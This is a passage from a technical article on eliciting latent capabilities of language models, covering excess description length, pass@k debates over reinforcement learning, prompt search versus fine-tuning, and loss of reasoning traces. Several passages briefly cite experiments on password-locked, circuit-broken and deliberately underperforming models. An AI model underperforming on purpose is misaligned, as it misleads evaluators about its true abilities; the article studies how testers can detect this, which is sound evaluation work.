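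Success with very few trained numbers is therefore good evidence that training surfaced an ability the model already had, but failure is only weak evidence that the ability must be taught. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on just 29 reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1 greatly improved the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-Instruct, while the 7-billion-weight version gained little or got worse. Yet Morris and colleagues improved the same 7-billion-weight model by training 13 numbers. A tester who tried only the 29 traces could have wrongly concluded that this model had little latent ability to reason.

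### Excess description length

Counting parameters shows how much new information training could add, which may be far more than it does add. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) measure the amount actually added in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*.

They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, with identical copies of a model. Alice has questions and answers, while Bob has only the questions. She wants him to end up with the same trained model as hers, but sending billions of weights would be expensive, so she sends the answers one at a time. Both use the current model's probabilities as a code, in which an answer with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. After each answer, they both train on it in exactly the same way, so their copies stay identical. As the model improves, the answers get cheaper to send. The total cost is

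$$\mathrm{MDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where θ_{i−1} is the weights after the first i − 1 examples. (MDL stands for minimum description length.) Part of this cost would remain even with the finished model, because some answers are unpredictable. The excess description length (EDL) subtracts that part:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \mathrm{MDL} - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

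L_test(θ*) is the average number of bits the final model needs to encode a new answer. The final model may have trained for many passes, but MDL counts each example only the first time the model sees it. If the answers are random choices among eight labels, a new answer takes 3 bits to encode both before and after training, so the expected EDL is 3n − 3n = 0. The model may memorise its training examples, but it learns nothing that helps with new ones.

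EDL would be hard to interpret as information gained if it were often negative. To rule this out on average, Donoway and colleagues assume that an update does not, on average, increase the expected loss L on new data:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta_j) \mid \theta_{j-1}\big] \le L(\theta_{j-1})$$

They call such training population-monotonic. Every earlier model then has an expected loss at least as high as the final model's, so the expected EDL, which sums the differences between the earlier losses and the final one, can't be negative. Gradient descent satisfies the condition on convex losses with a suitable step size, and so does stochastic gradient descent on smooth losses if the steps are small enough. Large steps can violate it, as can training long after the held-out loss has stopped falling. A tester should check the condition when training repeats one demonstration hundreds of times, as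 in some of the password experiments.

### Two small examples

Suppose a model can translate French words into eight languages and the task is to translate into one of them, but the input doesn't indicate which. The model gives each of the eight translations of "chat" a probability of 1/8. If all eight are different, encoding the answer "cat" takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits and identifies the language as English. An ideal learner then translates every later word into English with certainty, so encoding later answers takes no more bits. The EDL is 3 bits however many examples follow, although those 3 bits improve the translation of every word the model knows. This is a version of a toy model that Donoway and colleagues use to explain why one example can sometimes be enough.

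Now suppose that the model knows no French and has to learn 1,000 words separately, each with 1,024 possible translations. An unknown word costs log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits and a known one costs nothing. The training examples are random draws, so some words come up repeatedly before others appear at all. With K words and a saving of Δ bits for each learned word, Donoway and colleagues derive

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{EDL}] \approx K\Delta\left[1 - \left(1 + \frac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right]$$

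| Training examples | Choosing the language: total bits | Bits per example | Learning the words: total bits | Bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.03 | 47 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.003 | 2,600 | 2.6 |
| 1,800 | 3 | 0.002 | 5,400 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 0.0003 | 10,000 | 1.0 |

EDL per example falls from the start when training only has to identify the language, but when training has to teach the words, it first rises, peaking at about 0.298Δ when n is about 1.79 times K. It starts low in the second case because a model that has learned ten words still fails on 99% of the test words, so the final model needs almost as many bits per answer as the original.

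A tester could therefore fine-tune the original model on datasets of increasing size and plot EDL per example. A curve that falls from the start, with a small total EDL, suggests that training is surfacing an ability the model already had, while an early rise suggests that it is teaching a new one. The small datasets matter most, because both kinds of curve fall once there is plenty of data. Donoway and colleagues also recommend scoring only the answer. Otherwise the model may quickly learn a fixed phrase such as "The answer is", and the drop in loss can distort the curve.

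### How well the measure separates the two

Donoway and colleagues report that these patterns appeared in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models of 1 to 14 billion weights on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. In their most convincing test, they first taught a model to multiply. Training it on a later multiplication task then surfaced an existing ability instead of teaching a new one, and needed about a tenth to a hundredth of the information. *Bits That Count* extends the experiments to reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following, and finds that a few bits from a single example can often bring a model to a large part of its best performance.

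In the experiments, small adapters started to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter when training surfaced an existing ability, and above 1 bit per parameter when it taught a new one. At those rates, the 3 bits in the language example would need 30 to 300 parameters, which is close to the 10 to 100 that recovered up to half of the gap. The 10,000 bits for the vocabulary would need up to about 10,000 parameters.

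EDL depends on the training method as well as the model, so two testers using different learning rates can get different values for the same data. There is also no agreed number of bits at which training stops surfacing an existing ability and starts teaching a new one. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning and has not yet been extended to reinforcement learning. Donoway and colleagues leave open whether the early part of the curve can predict how well a model will eventually do, which an evaluator with little data would most like to know.

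A more basic problem is that a low EDL doesn't show that a prompt would have worked. The missing information might easily fit in a prompt, but the model also has to respond to it correctly. Vasudeva and colleagues' network had stored all its facts and still couldn't use the examples in its prompt. A high EDL could also mislead. If a circuit-broken model's ability came back only after a lot of training, it might look newly taught, even though the password could still bring it out.

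### What reinforcement learning adds

Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new reasoning abilities or only makes solutions they could already find more likely. Much of the evidence compares success in one attempt with success in many. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k, is

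$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, code and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models (the versions before reinforcement learning) overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts.

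Training can raise a model's average success in one attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises one to 60% but lowers the other to zero. Average success in one attempt rises from 5% to 30%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, and the trained model solves only one.

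Yue and colleagues also found that the trained model's solutions were among the base model's more probable outputs. They conclude that reinforcement learning stays within the base model's abilities, while training on solutions from a stronger model can go beyond them. They checked the probabilities on only two problems, so the attempt counts are better evidence.

The main objection is that a model given many attempts can guess the right answer. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted a solution only if its reasoning was also correct, and found that reinforcement learning then helped at every number of attempts. But guessing can't explain the whole result. Yue and colleagues found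 the same pattern on code, where a program has to pass a set of tests. They also read the base model's solutions to 25 GSM8K problems it rarely solved, and found that 24 of the problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) accepts that pass@256 falls but attributes the fall to overtraining. Training typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at 1 − (7/8)^256, or almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it can make the model's outputs less varied, so that the model loses rare solutions to other problems. In the paper's main run, continuing from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised the single-attempt success rate from 37.3% to 37.7% but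 lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Such training needs a method that penalises wrong answers outright, so that the model still learns when every attempt fails. Ordinary training also made solvable some problems that the base model had failed 256 times. This is good evidence that a drop in pass@256 can hide real gains, but weaker evidence that training teaches new abilities. A problem with a success rate of 0.1% has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the base model could probably already solve some of these problems, but only rarely.

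Part of the disagreement is about what "new" means. A language model gives every output some probability, however small, so a solution can only be called missing for a given number of attempts. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined a model's internals instead and found 13 features whose link to reasoning was near zero early in training and clear by the end. These features could be new, or training could have repurposed existing ones. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes long training runs that extended what models could solve on some tasks but stalled on others. It attributes many of the conflicting results to how well the base model already suited the task.

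The most detailed evidence comes from Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They let a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions.

| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 128 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
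| Qwen3-4B, after reinforcement learning | 19.8 | 39.4 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, base with borrowed tokens | 19.0 | 41.7 | 61.0 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 58.1 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, after reinforcement learning | 28.3 | 50.1 | 60.6 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, base with borrowed tokens | 27.2 | 51.7 | 64.2 | 72.5 |

The trained models' lead disappeared by 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But with one attempt, borrowed tokens recovered about 90% of the smaller model's gain, and with 256 attempts, the base model with borrowed tokens beat the trained model. So reinforcement learning had taught useful choices that didn't show up in the trained model's own pass@256. Zhang and colleagues say this doesn't prove that the trained model can reach solutions the base model can't.

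It is more useful for a tester to know how much of the gain a prompt could have produced. Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to start every answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, and this alone raised success in one attempt from 10.0% to 13.2%, or 35% of the gain. The rest was much harder to imitate. Forcing "Wait" at fixed kinds of position, to make the model pause and check its work as the trained model does, lowered success to 4.5%. There were roughly 250 borrowed tokens per answer, and which ones helped depended on the problem. A better prompt might still bring out many of those choices, but these results suggest that a model's score after reinforcement learning can be well above what any simple prompt would achieve, even if the base model could solve the same problems in 256 attempts.

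If someone can easily check whether an attempt worked, as with breaking into a computer system, they can keep trying until one does. A tester should then measure success over many attempts, using pass@256 or a similar score. Reinforcement learning that rewards single attempts can lower that score, so a tester who measured only the trained model could underestimate what the original model can do with repeated attempts.

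*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes assigning rewards at random during reinforcement learning, so that the rewards can't teach the model which answers are correct. Any improvement must then come from something else, most plausibly an ability the model already had. A large gain would suggest that the model's ordinary score understates its ability, but a small gain would show little, since random rewards don't favor correct answers.

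## When examples or trials are few

Fine-tuning sometimes does worse than prompting only because the tester has too little data. When Qwen3-32B was prompted to underperform, fine-tuning on four demonstrations restored its performance unreliably, but fine-tuning on sixteen did so reliably. With so little data, choosing from a short list of prompts has an advantage over adjusting billions of weights because there are fewer possibilities to search.

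### Why short lists are safer

Suppose a tester writes down K prompts in advance, scores each one on the same n examples and keeps the best. The winner's measured score will tend to be too high, because the tester chose it partly for its luck on those examples. Hoeffding's inequality limits how lucky one prompt can be. If the examples are independent draws and scores lie between 0 and 1, the chance that a prompt's measured score exceeds its true score by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). The chance that this happens to at least one of K prompts is at most K times that. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the finite-class bound, which holds for all K prompts at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

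$$\text{measured score} - \text{true score} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln K + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,024 prompts, 100 examples and 95% confidence, the right side is √((6.93 + 3.00)/200) ≈ 0.22, or 22 percentage points. The margin for a single prompt would be 12 points, so choosing among 1,024 adds only about 10. Limiting errors in both directions raises the 22 points to 23.

The rank-8 LoRA adapter from the earlier comparison has 65,536 numbers at 16 bits each. The natural logarithm of its number of possible settings is about 727,000, which gives a margin of about 6,000 percentage points. Two scores can't differ by more than 100 points, so the bound gives no information. Bringing the margin back to 22 points would take about 7 million examples.

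Prompts don't get this advantage just by being text. A search over every possible 200-token prompt has a margin of over 300 points on 100 examples, so its bound is also useless. Some searches over weights have a useful bound. Morris and colleagues trained 13 numbers that hold 208 bits in total, which gives a margin of about 10 points on the 7,500 GSM8K problems.

Fine-tuning can succeed even when the bound guarantees nothing, because the bound allows for the worst setting in the whole space, while gradient descent visits only a few settings near its starting point. One demonstration was often enough to unlock a password-locked model, though the bound gives no guarantee for training on so little data. Scarce training data can still make the fine-tuned model worse, but the tester can measure the finished model on 100 fresh examples. Because this tests only one candidate, the margin of error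 is 12 points however many weights changed.

Typical luck is also much smaller than the worst case. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning*, estimate the apparent gain from picking the best of k prompts when none is really better than the original:

$$\text{expected apparent gain} \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2 \ln k}$$

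Here σ is the standard deviation, across examples, of the difference in score between a new prompt and the original. In one of their runs σ was 0.18, which would give an apparent gain of about 7 points for 1,024 prompts and 100 examples. They treat the formula as a rough guide because prompts are not independent when a program writes them by revising earlier ones. This revision also breaks the finite-class bound's assumption that the list of prompts was fixed in advance.

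A short list of prompts may not contain a good one. If the best of the 1,024 prompts has a true score of 40% and fine-tuning could reach 80%, measuring the prompts accurately enough to pick the best one still gives only 40%.

### The same examples in the prompt or in the weights

Few-shot prompting became popular with GPT-3 in 2020, when a handful of examples in the prompt were enough for many tasks. A fair comparison with fine-tuning has to give both methods the same model and data. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2022 in which fine-tuning needed hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well. It also cites a 2023 comparison by Mosbach and colleagues, who argued that the two methods are more alike than they seem.

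Lampinen and colleagues either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on a dataset or put the dataset in its prompt. They then tested the model on conclusions that followed from the data but didn't appear in it. For the largest datasets, the prompt held only an eighth of the documents.

The first dataset had 3,600 sentences about fictional celebrities. For half of the celebrities, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of...". The model was tested on these celebrities by being given a description and having to choose the matching name from four options. It was nearly always right with the sentences in its prompt but almost never right after fine-tuning, although random guessing would have scored 25%. It did worse than guessing because the other celebrities also appeared with the description first, and the model had learned to follow any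 description with one of those celebrities' names. The near-zero score therefore reflects this misleading pattern as well as a failure to reverse the sentences.

Prompting beat fine-tuning by a smaller margin on 100 made-up comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". This may be partly because of the nonsense words, since the model also used its prompt less well when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. The syllogism dataset had 69 examples. One stated that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, and the model was tested on whether it would conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance, perhaps because simple word associations also lead to some of the valid conclusions, but prompting did much better.

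The largest dataset described a hierarchy of 110 categories in 2,200 short articles. It copied real relations between animals and objects but replaced the words with invented ones, so "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes". Prompting did moderately better than fine-tuning on this dataset. The fine-tuned model got some reversals right, probably because related facts in other articles pointed to the same answer. Both methods did poorly on categories for which the data gave only the parent.

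Fine-tuning improved a great deal when the researchers first had a language model write out what followed from the data. In one version, the model rephrased and reversed the sentences one at a time. In another, it saw the whole dataset and inferred links between each document and the rest. Fine-tuning on the original data plus these inferences did about as well as prompting on the celebrities and often better elsewhere. The inferences added no outside facts about the invented entities, so the original data already contained enough information, and ordinary fine-tuning had failed to make full use of it.

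These experiments test whether a model can learn new facts rather than whether a latent skill can be found. Glon was new to Gemini, so a prompt containing the dataset supplied information the model lacked, and such a prompt doesn't count as reasonable. The results are therefore not direct counterexamples to the dominance claim. They matter when a tester wants to know what a model could do with a technical manual, because fine-tuning on the manual's text may teach the model less than putting it in the prompt would. The tester could also do both.

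A preliminary experiment came closer to testing a skill. The model had to apply an invented procedure, loosely like taking a derivative, that turned 35^x into x^35 and "sin" into "meep". Prompting generally did better with few examples, but its score hardly changed as the researchers added more, while fine-tuning kept improving. Model size matters too. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller Gemini did worse with the hierarchy in its prompt than after plain fine-tuning.

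### Making a gradient step act like a prompt

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, asked whether training could prepare a model to learn from text as well as it reads. If c is a passage and L(c, θ) is the loss from predicting its tokens, one step of fine-tuning gives

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L(c, \theta)$$

where η is the step size. They searched for starting weights θ such that the model with weights θ′, without the passage, answers questions as the original model would with the passage in its prompt. This is called meta-training, because it trains the model to benefit from later training.

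On questions about Wikipedia passages, Llama 3.2 1B scored 87.7% with the passage in its prompt but 47.3% after one gradient step on the passage. Meta-training all the weights raised the second figure to 58.6%, and meta-training a LoRA adapter raised it to 72.0%. These figures come from a version that trained on correct answers, but training on the model's own prompted answers gave very similar results. Accuracy on reversed facts also improved substantially, though they remained harder than facts in their original order.

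Part of the gap between prompting and fine-tuning therefore comes from how the weights are arranged before training starts. But meta-training doesn't help a tester who has few examples, because it used about 82,000 passages with questions. One gradient step is also much less training than a normal fine-tuning run.

### A handful of examples of an ordinary task

*Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) offers a comparison closer to capability elicitation, using ordinary tasks with at most 16 examples each. The paper's own method, CT-KV, runs the examples through the model and stores the keys and values that its attention layers compute. It then trains those stored vectors by gradient descent, with the model's weights frozen. When training on one example, it hides that example's stored vectors so that the model can't copy the answer.

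| Method | 26 language tasks, GPT-2 | MMLU, Llama 3.2 3B | BIG-Bench Hard, Llama 3 8B | ARC puzzles, Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples per task | 16 | 16 | 10 | under 4 on average |
| No examples used | 34.9 | 35.8 | 40.9 | 1.0 |
| Examples in the prompt | 35.6 | 41.2 | 50.4 | 13.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter | 42.8 | 40.1 | 51.7 | 13.5 |
| Trained prefix, same size as CT-KV's | 41.1 | 38.8 | 52.8 | 20.5 |
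| CT-KV | 44.2 | 43.7 | 57.9 | 23.8 |

Plain fine-tuning beat prompting with worked examples by 7 points with GPT-2 and came within about a point of it on the other three benchmarks. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning needs hundreds of examples, though small models like these are also relatively poor at learning from a prompt.

The last two rows differ by 3 to 5 points despite having the same number of trained vectors, so the size of the search space can't explain the gap. CT-KV starts from the examples and the ordinary prefix starts from random tokens, but that difference doesn't explain the gap by itself either. When Lu and colleagues trained CT-KV without hiding each example's own vectors or randomly dropping others, it scored about the same as the ordinary prefix. With so few examples, preventing the model from memorising answers seems to have mattered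 more than how many numbers training could change. Fine-tuning weights with the other examples left in the prompt worked about as well as CT-KV, and a later section on combining the two searches discusses this.

### Learning from failures in words

A tester may have plenty of problems but be able to afford few rollouts, and a pass-or-fail grade provides at most one bit per rollout. The text that accompanies a failure, such as a compiler's error message, can contain much more. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, built a prompt search that uses this text. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) divides the training problems into one set for feedback and one for choosing between prompts, and starts from a simple prompt. It then repeats these steps:

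1. Pick a prompt from the current pool.
2. Run the model with it on three feedback problems, keeping the full text of each attempt and any comments from the grader.
3. Show all this to a language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same three problems. If the score hasn't improved, discard it.
5. Otherwise, score it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.

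When the rollouts run out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

The first step keeps the search varied. GEPA considers prompts that have the top score on at least one selection problem, removes any that another prompt makes redundant, and favours those that lead on more problems. For example, if prompt A solves problems 1 and 3 and prompt B solves only problem 2, GEPA keeps both, because B may contain a useful idea that A lacks, but it picks A twice as often. On four tasks, this rule gained 12.4 points over the original prompts, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt so far.

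Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt relative to the average score of attempts at the same problem. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B with the same simple prompts.

| Task | Original | After GRPO (24,000 rollouts) | With GEPA's prompts | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
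| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without revealing private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored about 6 points higher than GRPO on average, and Agrawal and colleagues report that it needed up to 35 times fewer rollouts. HotpotQA and HoVer account for more than nine tenths of GEPA's total lead, and its average lead on the other four tasks was under one point. The 35-fold figure comes from IFBench and counts only the 678 rollouts GEPA used to find its best prompt, but the whole search used 3,593. GRPO's test score on that task was lower than the original model's, so the original model beat it without any optimisation. Counting whole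 searches, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO.

Even so, HotpotQA is a serious counterexample to the dominance claim as a practical rule. A tester who took the fine-tuned model's 43.3% as the ceiling would have set it at least 19 points too low.

Much of what GEPA's prompts added was probably a clearer description of the job, which is the kind of help a reasonable prompt may give. The HotpotQA prompt that Agrawal and colleagues published, written for GPT-4.1 Mini, mostly explains how to search, for instance by looking for linked articles that the first search missed. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points. This evidence weakens the defence that GEPA's prompts aren't reasonable ones because they supply the ability, although GEPA does instruct the rewriting model to include specialised facts about the task.

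### Would more training have closed the gap?

On HotpotQA and HoVer, the two tasks with the largest gaps between the methods, GEPA read comments listing the relevant articles that the model had not yet found, while GRPO received only a score. The gaps may therefore come as much from the type of feedback as from whether the method changed the prompt or the weights. Supervised fine-tuning on good search queries would have been a useful third method to test.

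GRPO's settings could also explain part of the gap. The main runs trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter for 500 steps, with twelve attempts at each of four problems per step. Three of the six tasks had 150 training problems, so each of those problems got roughly 160 attempts. Agrawal and colleagues also accumulated gradients for 20 steps before each update. If these are the same steps as the 500, the weights changed only 25 times, which would be a very short run. The researchers tried several learning rates and other settings by hand, but they acknowledge that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands of attempts.

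The adapter is a less likely cause of GEPA's lead, given Thinking Machines' results with rank 1 adapters. GEPA also kept a similar lead when Agrawal and colleagues trained all the weights on a simplified version of HoVer, but they didn't repeat that check on the other five tasks.

In a later paper, *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, including Agrawal, state that prompt optimisation alone typically can't match the gains from changing the weights. They trained 8-billion-weight Qwen models on maths, predicting program outputs and a harder version of HoVer, for up to 1,500 steps or until scores levelled off. The results suggest a larger budget would remove some of GEPA's lead, but the tasks and training methods differ too much to say how much of the original 19 points would disappear.

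Training longer from a plain prompt may fall short of what is possible. On the harder HoVer, Tiwari and colleagues estimated that reinforcement learning would level off at 17.3% alone and at 25.0% with a prompt search running alongside it.

Prompt search can also improve beyond GEPA's results. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 9-billion-weight model to write prompts. The model reads ten attempts by another model and writes one prompt for the whole task. On two of three reasoning benchmarks, its prompts beat those from GEPA at GEPA's largest preset budget. On the third, a planning task, GEPA's prompt scored 50.8% and the trained model's prompts averaged 46.6%. Prompts that Claude Opus 5 wrote after reading ten attempts averaged 58.1% on that task. Training took 12,800 attempts at writing a prompt, with each usable prompt tried on ten questions,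 which Singhal and colleagues consider little compute.

### Why prompt search works on some tasks and not others

Replications in 2026 found that GEPA's gains depend heavily on the task. Giummarra and colleagues ran it on DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On the maths benchmark MATH-500, it raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. They attribute the DeepSeek gain mainly to the new prompt's formatting instructions, which asked for exact values instead of decimals and specified how to write multiple-choice answers, so that the answers suited the automatic grader better. To that extent, the higher score corrects an earlier underestimate of the model's mathematical ability and doesn't show that the ability improved.

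On HotpotQA, the same researchers found no improvement for either model, although GEPA had gained 20 points there in the original study. In that study, the model had to write its own search queries, and the prompts could improve those queries. Giummarra and colleagues gave the models the ten paragraphs directly, so the models didn't have to search.

SkillOpt edits a page of advice placed before each question. In a test on HotpotQA with Qwen, its score on the 100 examples used for selection rose by 15.6 points, but its score on 500 new questions fell by 3.2 points. Ordinary luck in selection is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

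Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, ran a search similar to GEPA on Qwen3.5-9B and varied which attempts the rewriting model read. Showing it only failures worked best on average. This raised accuracy on LiveBench-Math from 34.0% to 67.7% but lowered it on graduate-level science questions from 65.3% to 62.2%, even though the new prompt had scored best on the selection examples. No way of choosing attempts was best on all five datasets.

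Some prompt searches find no improvement. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), GEPA searched for a prompt that would make Qwen3-8B endorse a user's actions only when a human respondent had endorsed them. With 2,000 examples and about 8,000 evaluations, GEPA never found a prompt better than the original.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, explain why more data might not rescue a search like this. They found that GEPA improved a small Qwen model on IFBench but not on AIME. Suppose N prompts have true success rates p₁ to p_N on one question, with average p̄, and the tester samples M answers for each prompt. The expected variance of the measured scores is

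$$\underbrace{\frac{N-1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{M}}_{\text{luck in the answers}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{real differences}}$$

If half of 16 prompts have a true success rate of 45% and the other half 55%, the real differences contribute 0.0025 to the variance in their measured success rates. With one answer per prompt, luck contributes 0.232, about 93 times as much, so a search would choose almost at random. With 128 answers per prompt, luck contributes only 0.0018, and the better prompts begin to stand out.

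Adding more questions also reduces the effect of luck, but it can shrink the real differences between prompts' average scores. If one prompt is 10 points better on half of the questions and 10 points worse on the rest, its average advantage is zero. Gao and colleagues found this kind of cancellation on AIME, where different problems favoured different prompts. On IFBench, a prompt that helped with one question usually helped with others. Fine-tuning may handle mixed tasks better, since training can change how a model handles each kind of problem. However, a prompt can also give separate advice for each kind.

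They searched instead with only the questions on which prompts differed most. Searching with just two problems from AIME 2024 produced a prompt that also improved results on other reasoning benchmarks, whereas searching with all 30 had failed. But finding informative problems takes many trials. Their analysis of the 30 problems used 16 prompts and 128 answers to each problem per prompt, or about 61,000 answers in total.

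## Training on final answers and the loss of reasoning

Even with plenty of examples, fine-tuning can lower a model's score if the examples leave out reasoning that the model would otherwise have written. A reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace r between two special markers, then an answer a. Many datasets contain no traces, so fine-tuning on them also trains the model to skip the trace.

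When asked for 12 × 34, the model would normally open a trace, work out 48 and 360, add them, close the trace and write 408. If the demonstration is only "408", it starts with the answer, but the model gives almost all the probability at that position to the marker that opens a trace. Gradient descent lowers the score of each wrong token in proportion to its current probability, so nearly all of the reduction falls on that marker. At any later positions, training makes the rest of the answer more likely given the question alone.

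The model's actual chance of answering correctly is a sum over every trace it might write, including the empty trace ∅:

$$p_\theta(a \mid x) = \sum_r p_\theta(r \mid x)\; p_\theta(a \mid x, r)$$

Training on bare answers raises only the term with r = ∅. Suppose a model writes a trace 99% of the time, and is right 90% of the time with a trace and 20% without one. Its success rate is about 89%. The demonstrated output, a correct answer with no trace, has probability 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, so the loss is −ln 0.002 ≈ 6.2. Suppose that after training the model never writes a trace and is right 40% of the time. The loss has improved from 6.2 to 0.9, but the success rate has dropped from 89% to 40%.

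### Why written steps add computation

A transformer does a fixed amount of sequential work for each token. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so it must compute a one-token answer with no reasoning trace in at most 28 sequential layers, however hard the question is. If the model writes 200 tokens first, each pass can build on the tokens before it, and the longest chain of computation is about 200 × 28 = 5,600 layers.

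Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, studied transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. They proved that such a transformer, answering directly, can solve only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, a class called AC⁰. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can solve. Roughly, each written token can record the result of one gate for use in computing later tokens. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that steps add little power if their number grows with the logarithm of the input's length, and much more if it grows in proportion to the length itself.

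These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so we can't use them to estimate how much a real model loses on a benchmark. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculated that one related theorem would guarantee failure for Qwen2.5-7B only on prompts longer than about 10^(10^34) tokens. He therefore measured the effect directly by asking three models either to answer immediately, with a short output limit, or to write out their steps.

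| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, direct → with steps | Llama-3.1-8B, direct → with steps | Qwen2.5-32B, direct → with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
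| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

So a model that stops writing its steps should lose a great deal on maths and very little on questions that mostly require recall. Fine-tuning results are consistent with this. Kurtulush cites a 2021 experiment by Cobbe and colleagues, in which a model with 6 billion weights solved 20.6% of GSM8K problems after training on worked solutions but 5.2% after training on final answers alone. The multiplication networks described earlier also failed when trained only on problems and answers.

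### Reasoning-trace collapse

In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four open models that, unlike Cobbe and colleagues' model, already reasoned and so could lose that behavior. They trained a LoRA adapter for each model on 2,674 chemistry questions. The target responses gave a short explanation and then the answer, but no reasoning trace. This is a milder test than training on bare answers, because the model could still learn to write some steps in the visible response.

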